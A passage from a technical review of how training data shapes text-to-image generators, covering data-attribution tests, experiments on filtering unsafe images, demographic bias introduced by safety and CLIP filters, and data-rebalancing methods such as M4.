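The team also applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.4, using prompts and pictures from real users. Retraining that model for each query would have taken too much compute, so the team could check only whether the fast version of the method predicted the slow version's rankings. The fast version did this better than untuned features, but that shows only that two estimates agree. The team did not retrain the model without the top-ranked LAION images to see whether the generated picture changed.

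Even the slow rankings covered only a small part of the data. For each query, the team used a CLIP-based index to fetch 100,000 similar candidates from LAION-400M and ranked only those. This assumes that dissimilar images hardly matter, which is reasonable for an unusual object but doubtful for a stereotype. Ordinary pictures of women at work may influence how often a generator draws a male engineer, and a search for images resembling that engineer would probably miss them. Some of the candidates may also never have been among Stable Diffusion's training images, because the model was trained on parts of LAION-5B. The second formula would still score them, since it gives a score to any image, whether or not the model has seen it.

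The rankings also differed from those on COCO, where tuned image features predicted the slow method's results better than caption features did. On Stable Diffusion, image features without caption features did much worse. The slow method's scores apparently follow the wording of captions more closely in the larger model. This could help someone trace a link between a group and a word, or it could be an artifact of the method. Only retraining would show which is true.

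### How far the methods agree

Other tests of unlearning have gone much worse. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) relied on the fact that two diffusion models starting from the same random noise tend to produce nearly the same picture, even when one was retrained without a random 40% of the data. If a picture changes a lot after a targeted removal, that suggests the removed images mattered.

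One test of attribution methods removed the 2% of training images that a method ranked highest for each of 20 generated images, up to 40% of the data in total. The model was then retrained and the 20 images were generated again from the same noise. The score is the probability that an image changed more after this targeted removal than after random removal, so 0.5 is chance. In six runs on each of three image collections, the original unlearning method scored between 0.51 and 0.55, barely better than chance.

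In the COCO test in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, the same original method clearly affected both the loss and the regenerated pictures. The two teams used different generators, and Serrà and colleagues reimplemented the method with settings they had tuned on only one of their collections. They suspect that the method's settings are hard to get right. A method validated on one generator may therefore not work on another.

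Their own version scored 0.90, 0.84 and 0.76 on the three collections. It keeps training on the real data while it unlearns the generated picture, and stops when the loss on that picture approaches that of an untrained network. It also uses the same random noise to compute the loss before and after unlearning. Using fresh noise each time lowered performance by 19%, more than any other change they tried. Random noise may therefore explain part of the older method's trouble.

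Different methods also select different images. Serrà and colleagues compared the top-ranked training images for the same outputs and found that almost no two methods shared more than 35% of them. The overlap can be this low even when every method does better than chance, because many training images may have some influence. But it is unsafe to treat one method's list as the source of a harmful picture when other methods produce such different lists.

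Even the ranking of the methods depends on the test. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works without the generator, cutting the generated image and the training images into small patches and scoring each training image by how closely its patches match. The first test was the linear datamodeling score, computed using models trained on 64 random halves of the data. On generated faces, D-TRAK scored 16.8%, the patch method 13.9% and CLIP similarity 3.0%, out of a possible 100%.

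They then removed the 1,000 highest-ranked images and regenerated the pictures. This time, removing the images ranked highest by their own method changed the pixels more than removing those ranked highest by D-TRAK. For faces, the median distance was 14.4, against 13.2 for D-TRAK. Removing D-TRAK's images changed the content slightly more, as measured by CLIP. For a stereotype, the content matters far more than the pixels, since a new background can change most of a picture while the person in it stays the same.

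A method that compares only pictures needs no access to the model, so it would be valuable for closed generators if the investigator had their training data. But it gives the same answer for every model trained on that data, so it could not explain why one generator drew stereotyped pictures and another did not. It also cannot detect when a caption tied a harmless portrait to crime.

### Tests that use a known source

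Some researchers test attribution methods without retraining by fine-tuning a model on images they choose. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on one or a few example images, generated new pictures of the same object or style, and checked whether attribution methods ranked the examples above random LAION images. Fine-tuning takes about six minutes per model, so they could make more than 18,000 models. They know that the examples influenced the generated pictures, but the original training data did too.

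This is good evidence that a method can recover a strong, recent influence from a handful of images, but weaker evidence that it can trace an association spread over millions of image-text pairs used throughout training. Planting many mildly skewed pairs among ordinary ones would be a closer test for stereotypes.

Other tests check only whether the top-ranked training images have the right style or subject. *Attributing How, Not Just Which* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares how a generator's internal activations change during denoising when one part of the prompt, such as the art style, changes. The ten top-ranked paintings always had the same style as the generated picture, whether the data contained two styles or five. But a painting in the right style may still have had little effect on the model. If the generated picture shows a man, a list of photographs of men passes the same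 kind of test without explaining why the generator drew a man.

### Attributing to groups of images

Stereotypes are better attributed to groups of training images than to single images, because the skew exists only across many image-text pairs. For example, a hundred thousand accurate photographs of arrested men can link an ethnic group to arrest if they show that group more often than others, although no single photograph does so. The effect of a group of images may also differ from the sum of their individual effects, as it does for duplicates.

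Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, estimate what a generator would have been like without a whole group. They fine-tune a copy of the trained model to forget the group while keeping its predictions on all other images close to the original's. For a generated image *x* with prompt *c*, the score of group *k* is

$$\mathrm{GUDA}_k(x,c)=\mathrm{ELBO}(x\mid c;\,\theta_{\text{full}})-\mathrm{ELBO}(x\mid c;\,\theta_{-k})$$

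The evidence lower bound (ELBO) is a lower limit on the log probability that the model assigns to the image. A positive score means the image is less probable under the model that has unlearned the group. Investigators need only one unlearned model per group and can reuse it for every image, which makes it much easier to study many outputs.

Murata and colleagues compared the scores with actual retraining. On CIFAR-10, they trained ten models, each without one class, to find which class mattered most for each of 2,048 generated images. Their method agreed with retraining for 72.7% of the images and took two hours, compared with 208 for retraining. Simply choosing the class most similar to the generated image agreed with retraining for 66.2%. DAS, a gradient method whose scores they combined over each class, reached 71.6%, so on this test their method's advantage over single-image scores was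 mainly speed.

The gain in accuracy was larger for art styles. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 60 styles and tested 16 of them. Their method's top-ranked style matched the one identified by retraining for 45.6% of the pictures, compared with 33.8% for similarity, 4.7% for the original single-image unlearning method, and about 6% for guessing. The method was much less reliable beyond the top few styles, with a rank correlation of only 0.24 over all 16. The comparison models also started from the same pretrained Stable Diffusion, so the test cannot measure what they had already learned about art from LAION.

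Murata and colleagues caution that applying the method to demographic groups would need careful thought about fairness. There is also a practical problem, because if the investigator removes every picture of Middle Eastern people, the generator will probably stop drawing them as terrorists, but only because it can hardly draw them at all. Groups based on the source or kind of pair, such as arrest reports from local newspapers or stills from action films, are more useful because removing one leaves other pictures of the same people in the data.

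The ELBO also measures how probable one picture is, whereas a stereotype is about which of two people the generator is more likely to draw. An investigator could adapt the score by making two pictures of a thief, $x_A$ and $x_B$, that differ only in the person's apparent group. Treating the ELBO as if it were the log-probability gives

$$\mathrm{GUDA}_k(x_A,c)-\mathrm{GUDA}_k(x_B,c)\approx\log\frac{p_{\text{full}}(x_A\mid c)}{p_{\text{full}}(x_B\mid c)}-\log\frac{p_{-k}(x_A\mid c)}{p_{-k}(x_B\mid c)}$$

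If the average result over many such pairs of pictures is positive, the training images in group *k* make the generator more likely to draw *A* as the thief. Murata and colleagues tested only object classes and art styles, so this use would need to be checked separately against the results of retraining.

### From one picture to a pattern

A single picture of a male thief is not evidence of bias, since an unbiased generator would also draw some male thieves. Serrà and colleagues found that the top-ranked training images for different outputs overlapped about as little as random choices would. Their outputs did not share a theme, so the overlap may be greater for pictures from one prompt, but the top-ranked training images for one picture of a thief are still a poor guide to those for the others.

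*Concept-TRAK* distinguishes local attribution, for a concept in one picture, from global attribution, for a concept across everything the model generates. For global attribution, the team generated 256 images that shared a concept but varied in other ways, and averaged their gradients. Averaging tends to cancel the details that differ between the images and leave what they have in common. On celebrity portraits, all three tested methods then returned only training images with the right attribute. When D-TRAK used single pictures, about half of the images it returned had the right attribute.

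However, averaging keeps everything the pictures share, including the masks and dark streets in pictures of thieves. The investigator therefore still needs to subtract one average from another, such as the average for female thieves from the average for male ones. *Concept-TRAK* uses a similar contrast for concepts named in the prompt, comparing the model's response to "pencil drawing of Pikachu" with its response to "pencil drawing". For a trait that the prompt leaves open, *Concept-TRAK* suggests defining the concept with a separate classifier, which could add its own bias.

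The result would still be a hypothesis about which kind of training pair produced the pattern. Testing it requires removing those pairs, retraining and measuring many new outputs. Zhang and colleagues offer a template in a smaller experiment, separate from their main tests. They retrained a generator without one of two painting styles, and again without the same number of randomly chosen paintings. They then compared the denoising error on pictures in the missing style and in the other style:

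$$\Delta_c=\big[L^{\text{removed}}(Q_c)-L^{\text{random}}(Q_c)\big]-\big[L^{\text{removed}}(Q_{\text{other}})-L^{\text{random}}(Q_{\text{other}})\big]$$

Here $Q_c$ is a set of pictures in the removed style and $Q_{\text{other}}$ is a set in the remaining style. The random removal controls for the smaller training set, and the second bracket controls for any general change in the model. The result was positive for both styles, so removing a style hurt that style in particular.

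To study a stereotype, one can measure the share of generated people who appear to belong to group A instead of the denoising error. The percentages in this table are invented.

| Prompt | After removing the suspected pairs | After removing control pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a thief" | 40% | 58% | −18 points |
| "a person" | 15% | 17% | −2 points |

The effect on the association is −18 − (−2), or −16 points. Without the second prompt, the investigator could mistake a general fall in pictures of group A for a weaker link with crime.

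If the suspected pairs are arrest photographs of group A, removing them also reduces the number of crime captions in the corpus. Removing random pairs as a control would not reproduce that loss. A better control would remove the same number of crime captions regardless of who is pictured, so that only the balance between groups differs.

The test also needs enough outputs. With 1,000 images per prompt and model, sampling error alone leaves an uncertainty of up to about six points in the final effect. Generating the images from the same starting noise in every model should reduce this uncertainty, though each version of the model still needs several training runs. The investigator should choose the suspected pairs and the prompts before seeing the results, and include prompts that were not used in the attribution.

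Removing only some of the suspected image-text pairs can give a misleadingly weak result. *Concept-TRAK* points out that a generator can learn a common attribute from a few examples, so removing half of the available examples may have almost no effect. The effect can then rise sharply once enough are removed. Testing the removal of a quarter, half and all of the suspected pairs would show whether the investigator has stopped too early.

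Retraining a model to test every hypothesis would take a lot of compute, even on a small corpus. Group unlearning could narrow the choice to one or two kinds of image-text pair, so that only those need full retraining. The design is simpler for unsafe images. Researchers have varied the share of unsafe images in the training data and measured how often the resulting generators produce them.

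## Filtering unsafe images out before training

Developers have filtered sexual and violent images out of training data since at least 2022, but comparing released models, such as successive versions of Stable Diffusion, cannot isolate the effect of a filter. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *No Safe Dose* by training the same text-to-image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. They counted an image as unsafe if LlavaGuard, an automatic classifier, put it in one of nine categories, such as nudity, violence, weapons, hate or self-harm. They did not record which groups of people appeared in the generated images, so their results show how readily the generators produce unsafe images but do not cover stereotypes.

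### One generator, seven corpora

The team combined three public datasets into a pool of 7.94 million captioned images, all made by other image generators, mostly FLUX. LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 of them (1.2%) as unsafe. The team then built seven training corpora. One was the full pool, and another left out every flagged image. Two more included extra copies of flagged images, which raised their share of the data to 5% and 9.6%. The other three were smaller samples. The team trained generators with 1.2 billion parameters on these corpora, each for 100,000 steps with the same settings, random seed and text encoder (T5-Gemma).

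Each model then produced 10,000 images from 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 adversarial prompts for unsafe content. The table shows the percentage of images that LlavaGuard classified as unsafe.

| Images in corpus | Share flagged | Number flagged | All prompts | Harmless prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
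| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% | 0.6% | 23.8% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% | 1.5% | 29.0% |

At full scale, unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 26.4% as the share of flagged images in the training data grew, and most of the increase came before that share reached 5%. Three other automatic judges gave different absolute rates but the same ranking, with the filtered corpus lowest, the original next and the 5% corpus highest.

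Friedrich and colleagues describe 20.6% unsafe output from 1.2% unsafe training data as a 17-fold amplification. This is misleading because nine in ten test prompts are requests for unsafe content, and when the generator was trained without any flagged images, 16.6% of its output was still unsafe, four percentage points less.

The team summarizes all seven results with a curve that levels off:

$$q(p)=16.6+10.6\,\frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16}+p^{1.16}}$$

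Here *p* is the flagged share of the corpus and *q* the predicted share of unsafe output, both in percent. The curve suggests that an imperfect filter can achieve most of the reduction that a perfect one would. If flagged images make up 1.2% of a corpus and a filter catches 90% of them, their share falls to about 0.12%. The formula then predicts 17.3% unsafe output, compared with 21.9% with no filter and 16.6% with a perfect one. The formula has four fitted parameters and was fitted to only four different shares, so its shape between them is uncertain. A later model trained with 0.6% flagged images produced 18.4% unsafe output on a subset of the prompts, somewhat below the predicted 19.9%.

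To check whether the difference was due to chance, the team retrained the generator on each corpus with four more random seeds. Over all five seeds, the average was 17.7% for the filtered corpus and 21.8% for the original. Results hardly varied for the original corpus but ranged from 14.5% to 19.3% for the filtered one. The five filtered runs give a 95% range of roughly 15.3–20.1%, which is wider than the published range but still below the results for the original corpus. The published grid of results has the same five numbers in its first row and first column. This looks like a copying error, so the averages may be slightly off.

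### Proportion or number of unsafe images

Three of the corpora, with 8 million, 1 million and 100,000 images, have the same flagged share, 1.2%, but contain 96,000, 12,100 and 1,200 flagged images. The number of flagged images does not appear to matter most, because the smallest corpus produced a less safe model than the other two. The team attributes this to the lack of variety in only 100,000 images. The results for 8 million and 1 million images did not differ significantly. The team then kept the number fixed and raised the share by putting the same 96,000 flagged images into a corpus of 1 million. Unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%.

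These comparisons can't separate the effect of a higher proportion of flagged images from the effect of more exposure to them, because every run used 25.6 million training examples, counting repeats. Flagged images made up about 310,000 of those examples at a share of 1.2%, whatever the size of the corpus, and about 2.5 million at 9.6%.

To separate the effect of the proportion of flagged images from the effect of total exposure to them, the team trained a model on 0.6% flagged images for twice as long, so that it processed about as many as the 1.2% model had in a normal run. Its rate of unsafe output was 18.8%, compared with 18.4% after a normal run, while the 1.2% model scored 20.0% on the same prompts. This suggests that proportion matters more than total exposure, but the 1.2-point gap between the two models is within sampling error, and the team trained the 0.6% model only once.

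If a model's behavior depends on the proportion of unsafe images in its training data, a developer can test a filter on a million images and expect a similar effect on eight million, though nobody has checked whether this holds for billions. In that case, deleting a few hundred unsafe images from a web-scale corpus would have almost no effect, because they make up such a small share of the data.

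### Prompts and categories that respond

On harmless prompts, every model produced about 1% unsafe images, which is roughly the judge's error rate. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that unsafe training data affect only people who ask for unsafe content. But with about ten unsafe images per thousand prompts, the test could easily miss a small increase.

A judge looking for nudity or sexual acts could also miss milder problems. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that an early version of that generator occasionally drew suggestive images for innocent prompts, such as someone enjoying a picnic in a park. The problem was most noticeable in images of women.

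The effect of the training data also depended on the kind of unsafe image. This table shows six of the nine categories. The last three columns give the percentage of all outputs in each category at three levels of flagged training data.

| Category | Share of the 96,000 flagged images | Output at 0% | Output at 1.2% | Output at 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.71% | 4.54% | 5.07% |
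| Violence | 14.3% | 4.98% | 5.47% | 7.11% |
| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.39% | 3.20% | 3.88% |
| Weapons or drugs | 37.5% | 2.92% | 3.72% | 3.68% |
| Hate | 3.2% | 0.57% | 0.45% | 1.21% |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 0.23% | 0.18% | 0.60% |

Nudity and sexual content followed the flagged share most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.96 across the seven corpora. Weapons and drugs made up the largest part of the flagged images but added only 0.8 points. A filter should therefore prioritize the categories that transfer most strongly, which are not necessarily the most common.

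Hate and self-harm showed no significant trend. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a generator needs examples to learn what a naked body looks like, whereas humiliation depends on the context of a scene and may come through the text encoder. A simpler explanation is that the corpus contained only about 3,000 flagged images of hate and 200 of self-harm. The team raised the flagged share by adding equal numbers of copies from each category, so at 9.6% each self-harm image appeared about 400 times. Repeating 200 images is a poor test of how thousands of different ones would affect a model. The result is therefore weak evidence that filtering hateful images is useless, though an image filter would miss hateful captions on harmless pictures.

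### Unsafe output from safe images

Removing every flagged image eliminated only about a fifth of the unsafe output, possibly because LlavaGuard missed some unsafe images. At least two of the three other judges flagged about 80,000 (1.0%) of the images it passed. Friedrich and colleagues consider this far too few to explain the remaining unsafe output. But in their main experiment, a flagged share of 1.2% raised unsafe output by four points, so the missed images could account for part of the remainder.

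Retraining on stricter data is a better test. The team kept only the 6.69 million images that all four judges rated safe, discarding another 14.7% of the filtered corpus. Unsafe output fell from 16.6% to 13.6%, but the team trained this version only once, and chance differences between runs can be that large. When the team compared two smaller corpora of 769,000 images each, the strict filter lowered the rate from 15.3% to 13.8%.

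Another possible reason is that the training images were synthetic. To test this, the team trained the generator on 1.49 million real images from the MONET dataset, all of which LlavaGuard had rated safe. Unsafe output rose to 23.1%. The smaller corpus cannot explain the rise, since training on half as many synthetic images had produced 15.3%. Unsafe images that LlavaGuard missed probably cannot explain it either, because the other judges flagged a smaller share of the real images than of the synthetic ones. The team did not train a model on unfiltered real images, so it is unknown how much filtering real images reduces unsafe output.

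Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the generator composes unsafe images from safe parts. A model that has learned kitchen knives, people lying on the ground and red liquid from separate harmless pictures could combine them when a prompt asks for a stabbing. The small generator in the *Concept-TRAK* experiment did something similar when it drew red triangles without having trained on any. Violence accounts for 5.0 of the 16.6 points that remain after ordinary filtering, more than any other category. This fits the explanation, because violent scenes are probably easier to assemble from everyday objects than nudity is.

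The argument is by elimination, since nobody has removed the safe parts to see whether the unsafe images disappear. Some of the remaining unsafe output may also be judging errors, because an automatic judge may classify a badly drawn body as injured or naked. A quarter of the way through training, when models draw worse, those trained on the filtered and original corpora both had unsafe rates of about 34% with one seed and 29% with another. The rates fell as training continued, but the final models probably still draw some distorted bodies.

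The team also ran each of 256 prompts through the filtered model 16 times, with different random noise each time. For 57% of the prompts, no image was unsafe; for 40%, some were; and for 2%, all were. A user who gets a safe image can therefore often get an unsafe one by trying the same prompt again.

### Changing the text encoder

Some of the unsafe output could come from the text encoder, which other developers had trained on their own data. To test this, the team trained four more generators, two with CLIP's text encoder and two with that of SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had retrained to avoid unsafe content. For each encoder, the team trained one generator on the original corpus and one on the filtered corpus. The table shows the share of outputs that each judge rated unsafe.

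| Encoder and corpus | LlavaGuard | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma 2 | Stable Diffusion safety checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, original | 18.5% | 10.2% | 20.7% | 11.8% |
| CLIP, filtered | 14.7% | 7.7% | 17.2% | 9.2% |
| SafeCLIP, original | 13.0% | 6.2% | 14.4% | 7.9% |
| SafeCLIP, filtered | 9.6% | 3.9% | 11.1% | 5.9% |

By LlavaGuard's ratings, filtering alone lowered unsafe output by 3.8 points, and the safer encoder alone lowered it by 5.5. Using both lowered it by 8.9 points, close to the 9.3 that the separate reductions add up to, so the two measures apparently prevent mostly different unsafe images. The safer encoder helped more than filtering did by all four judges' ratings.

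Friedrich and colleagues report a 53% reduction from the two measures together, but they calculate it from the T5-Gemma model's 20.6%. The 53% therefore includes the 2.1-point drop from switching to ordinary CLIP. The reduction from ordinary CLIP to SafeCLIP is 48%.

The team also looked for a source of unsafe output in the T5-Gemma encoder. They averaged its vectors for 400 unsafe prompts and for 400 safe ones, took the difference as an "unsafe direction", and removed that direction from every prompt. Unsafe output was 15.6% before and 16.8% after, a difference within sampling error. They take this as a sign that the image-generating network is responsible for much of the remaining unsafe output. But the test rules out only a single direction, and the encoder could represent unsafe meanings in a more complicated way.

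### Fine-tuning on safe images

Developers usually fine-tune a generator after its main training to make its pictures more attractive. Friedrich and colleagues did this with Alchemist, a set of about 3,350 high-quality images that all four judges rated safe. Unsafe output still rose in every model, including from 16.6% to 25.3% in the filtered model.

The team points out that filtering still helped after fine-tuning, since the gap between the models trained on 0% and 9.6% flagged images narrowed only from 9.8 to 6.9 points. But a developer would normally choose between filtering the corpus and leaving it as it is, with 1.2% of its images flagged. Fine-tuning raised the model trained on the original corpus to 26.6%, so the benefit of filtering shrank from 4.0 points to 1.3, and a 1.3-point difference could be due to chance.

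The safer encoder kept most of its advantage. In a shorter version of the test, the filtered SafeCLIP model rose from 9.2% to 18.6% and the filtered T5-Gemma model rose from 15.8% to 24.5%, which narrowed the gap between them from 6.6 to 5.9 points.

It is unclear why safe images have this effect. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes the generator more capable and its pictures more realistic, which makes its unsafe images easier to recognize. They see a similar pattern across 17 open generators released between October 2022 and early 2026, with unsafe output on the same prompts rising by about six points a year. But those generators also differ in many other ways, including their developers' safety policies. Size alone does not seem to matter, since a model three times larger scored 16.3% on the filtered corpus and 19.7% on the original.

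### Limits of the experiment

The main limit is the synthetic training data. The images came from FLUX and Midjourney, whose developers may have filtered their own data and blocked some prompts, so the flagged images could be milder or more uniform than those on the web. Friedrich and colleagues write that uncurated web data already produce about half of the maximum effect, because half the rise on the fitted curve occurs at a share of 1.2%. That does not follow, because 1.2% is the share in their synthetic corpus.

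The results also come from one family of generators with at most 3.6 billion parameters. Apart from the comparison between the filtered and original corpora, most comparisons rest on one or two training runs. The team could not use illegal images, so the results do not show how well filtering prevents a model from producing them.

Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which develops FLUX and supplied computing resources for the study. The company has an interest in how much responsibility for unsafe images falls on training data rather than users' prompts. Researchers can request the trained models, generated images and safety ratings, which makes the results easier to check.

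### Women and topics lost to filters

The filtered and original models scored almost the same on realism (FID of 28.1 and 27.9, where lower is better), match with the prompt (CLIPScore of 0.261 and 0.260) and appeal to people (ImageReward of −1.23 and −1.19). Because these scores are averages over 30,000 pictures generated from everyday captions, they would hardly change if a model lost the ability to draw classical nudes or drew fewer women.

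In 2022, OpenAI found that filtering sexual and violent images out of training data also changed the gender balance of the people a generator depicted. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company trained classifiers to find these images and set them to catch as many as possible, even if they also removed harmless ones. The filter discarded about 5% of the data, most of which did not violate OpenAI's policy. The company then trained one version of GLIDE, an earlier generator, on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data. The filtered model produced less explicit content. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more images of men than of women, and the filtered model produced images almost only of men.

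The captions showed a smaller skew. Filtering reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%. If both words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to about 48% of their combined uses. This seems too small to explain the change for "a ceo" by itself. The filter may have removed more of the images relevant to that prompt, or guidance during generation may have exaggerated a small shift. OpenAI published no counts for the CEO images, so the size of the change is unknown.

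OpenAI gives two likely reasons for the loss of images of women: web images show women in sexual contexts more often, and the classifiers may be biased. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested the second explanation on three classifiers, using images they treated as safe. The classifier that LAION supplied with LAION-5B flagged 18.5% of images of women and 0.7% of images of men in Google's Conceptual Captions, a set of web images, and 5.1% and 0.8% in MS COCO. It flagged one of nearly 12,000 pictures without people.

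Some of the web images may have been borderline, which would exaggerate the gap. But many showed women playing sports, eating or posing for a camera, and maps of the pixels that most influenced the LAION classifier highlighted mainly faces, especially women's. If a corpus contained equal numbers of safe images of women and men, filtering it at the rates measured on the web images would reduce women's share to about 45%. The classifier also flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people (8.4% versus 1.9%), and people aged 15 to 29 more often than older adults.

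The Stable Diffusion safety checker, one of the four tools in Friedrich and colleagues' strict filter, flagged 5.5% of the women and 4.1% of the men in the web images. The researchers did not report who appeared in the 14.7% of images that the strict filter discarded.

An overly strict filter can remove images of people in general. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says that the company filtered version 2.0's training data with LAION's classifier, which sharply reduced the number of people in the data. Users then found it harder to generate good pictures of people. For version 2.1, the company loosened the filter and trained the model further. OpenAI made a similar change for DALL·E 3, relaxing its broad filters and adding narrower ones for graphic sexual and hateful images, partly to reduce the bias against drawing women. OpenAI reports that the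 people DALL·E 3 drew by default were disproportionately white, female and young. The new filters may not be the reason for this pattern, because much else had changed since DALL·E 2.

Filters can also remove whole topics. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) reports that three classifiers wrongly flagged artistic nudes as unsafe, and two of them did so significantly more often when the artwork showed women. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) found that filtering out images of children gives only limited protection against abuse imagery and makes it harder to generate ordinary child-related concepts.

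### Groups lost to CLIP-score filtering

A filter can skew a corpus even if its purpose is unrelated to safety. *Who's in and who's out?* examines a CLIP filter that kept the best-matching 30% of CommonPool's image-text pairs. The filter discarded more data about LGBTQ+ people and also widened the gap between men and women. Among 11,000 images with a single detected face, the unfiltered data had 42.1% more men than women and the filtered data had 63.9% more, so women's share fell from about 41% to 38%.

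When the study grouped faces by their similarity to portraits of people who had reported their own race, images in the Black group passed most often and those in the Asian group least often, so minority groups did not all lose a larger share of images than the majority. Within the Black group, 35% of images of men passed, compared with 29% for women. These labels come from software and contain errors. The differences may also reflect the websites the images came from, because some sites have better alt-text than others.

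The filter may change associations too. Captions with "technology" or "career" passed more often when they also mentioned a man, and captions with "queen" passed more often when they also mentioned a woman. These examples were picked because they had the largest differences among many common words, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

The same concern applies to other kinds of filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, found that filters for harmful text also made vulnerable groups more underrepresented in text corpora. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) describes a way to filter data for CLIP models and warns that such filters can favor popular views and worsen performance on minority ones. It suggests varying the level of filtering by subgroup.

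### Correcting for what the filter removed

OpenAI kept its filter for DALL·E 2 but gave more weight to the remaining images of the kinds it had removed most. The company trained a small classifier to guess whether an image *x* came from the unfiltered or the filtered data, and multiplied the training loss for that image by

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the image gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, so it counts four times as much in training. OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier because a strong one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of recognizing broad types of image that the filter had made rarer.

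With these weights, the changes in how often "woman" and "man" appeared shrank to about 1% each. The company also fine-tuned the filtered model using the weights, and on the prompts that had shown the problem, the model's output became much closer to the unfiltered model's. The method corrects only the bias that the filter added, so a generator that drew mostly male CEOs before filtering would still do so. It also cannot restore a type of picture that the filter removed completely, because no examples remain to receive the extra weight.

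## Rebalancing the data early or late in training

Rebalancing changes the data to match a target the developer chooses, even if the web never matched it, whereas OpenAI's reweighting only undid the changes its filter had made. Rebalancing can therefore address stereotypes that a filter misses because each picture and caption behind them is harmless on its own.

Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 photographs of people from group A and 10,000 of people from group B. Captions mention arrests in 300 of the group A photographs and 100 of the group B photographs, and ten of those captions in each group are hateful. Deleting the examples with hateful captions leaves 290 and 90, so the ratio between the groups rises from 3 to about 3.2. Deleting all 400 would remove the skew, but the model would no longer learn what an arrest looks like. Rebalancing would keep 100 from each group, so the model could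 still learn about arrests, but a person's apparent group would no longer help it pick the right caption.

Girrbach and colleagues found that corpus counts predict much of the gender skew in CLIP, but they did not establish whether changing the counts would change the model. The largest test of this is *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study that trained more than 150 models on balanced and unbalanced data.

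### Two definitions of bias

The study separates how often a group appears from what it appears with. Let $s_k$ be 1 if a training pair shows group *k* and 0 otherwise, let $y_r$ be 1 if the pair shows or mentions occupation *r*, and let $\pi_k$ be the share that the developer wants group *k* to have. The representation bias and association bias of the data are

$$\mathrm{RB}=\max_k\big|\pi_k-\mathbb{E}[s_k]\big|,\qquad \mathrm{AB}=\max_{k,r}\big|\mathbb{E}[y_r\mid s_k=1]-\mathbb{E}[y_r\mid s_k=0]\big|$$

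Representation bias is the largest gap between a group's actual and target share. Association bias is the largest difference in how often an occupation appears with and without a group. This invented example has two groups, each with a target share of 50%, and one occupation.

| Corpus | Men (pilots) | Women (pilots) | RB | AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 700 (70) | 300 (6) | 0.20 | 0.08 |
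| Equal numbers of men and women | 300 (30) | 300 (6) | 0 | 0.08 |
| Equal numbers and equal shares of pilots | 300 (6) | 300 (6) | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the corpus has as many women as men, but 10% of the men are still pilots, compared with only 2% of the women. A developer who only equalizes the group sizes therefore leaves the stereotype in the data.

For a trained model, the definitions use the model's probabilities instead of labels in the data. A model has representation bias if it tends to give "man" a higher probability than "woman" for pictures that give no evidence of either. It has association bias if it gives "pilot" a higher probability for pictures of men than for pictures of women.

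Because association bias is a difference between rates, it can look negligible for rare words. If 0.3% of the pictures of one group and 0.1% of all other pictures have captions about crime, the association bias is only 0.002, even though pictures of that group are three times as likely to have such a caption.

### Multi-Modal Moment Matching

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues balance the data with an algorithm called Multi-Modal Moment Matching, or M4. Its inputs are the group and occupation labels for each training pair, the target shares and the amount of bias to tolerate. Its output is a weight *q* for each pair, which serves as the probability of keeping that pair. The weights should satisfy

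$$\big|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)]\big|\le\epsilon_R,\qquad \big|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\,y_r]\big|\le\epsilon_D$$

for every group *k* and occupation *r*. The first condition brings each group to its target share. Once that holds, the second makes the covariance between group and occupation nearly zero. For two yes-or-no variables, zero covariance means independence, so knowing the group no longer helps to predict the occupation.

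Many sets of weights can meet these conditions, and M4 looks for the one closest to keeping every pair at the same rate η. It reads the pairs one at a time and maintains a price for each condition, which rises while the weighted data violate it. If all pairs are equally useful, the weight is

$$q=\min\{1,\;\max\{0,\;\eta-v^{\top}a-\mu\}\}$$

*v* is the list of penalties, *a* is this pair's contribution to each violation, and μ keeps the average weight at η. Suppose η is 0.9, the penalty for too many male pilots is 0.4, and μ and all other penalties are zero. With a target of 50%, a male pilot contributes 0.5 to that violation, so M4 keeps the pair with probability 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. A female pilot contributes −0.5, which would give a probability of 1.1, so M4 always keeps the pair. It keeps pairs showing people with other jobs with probability 0.9.

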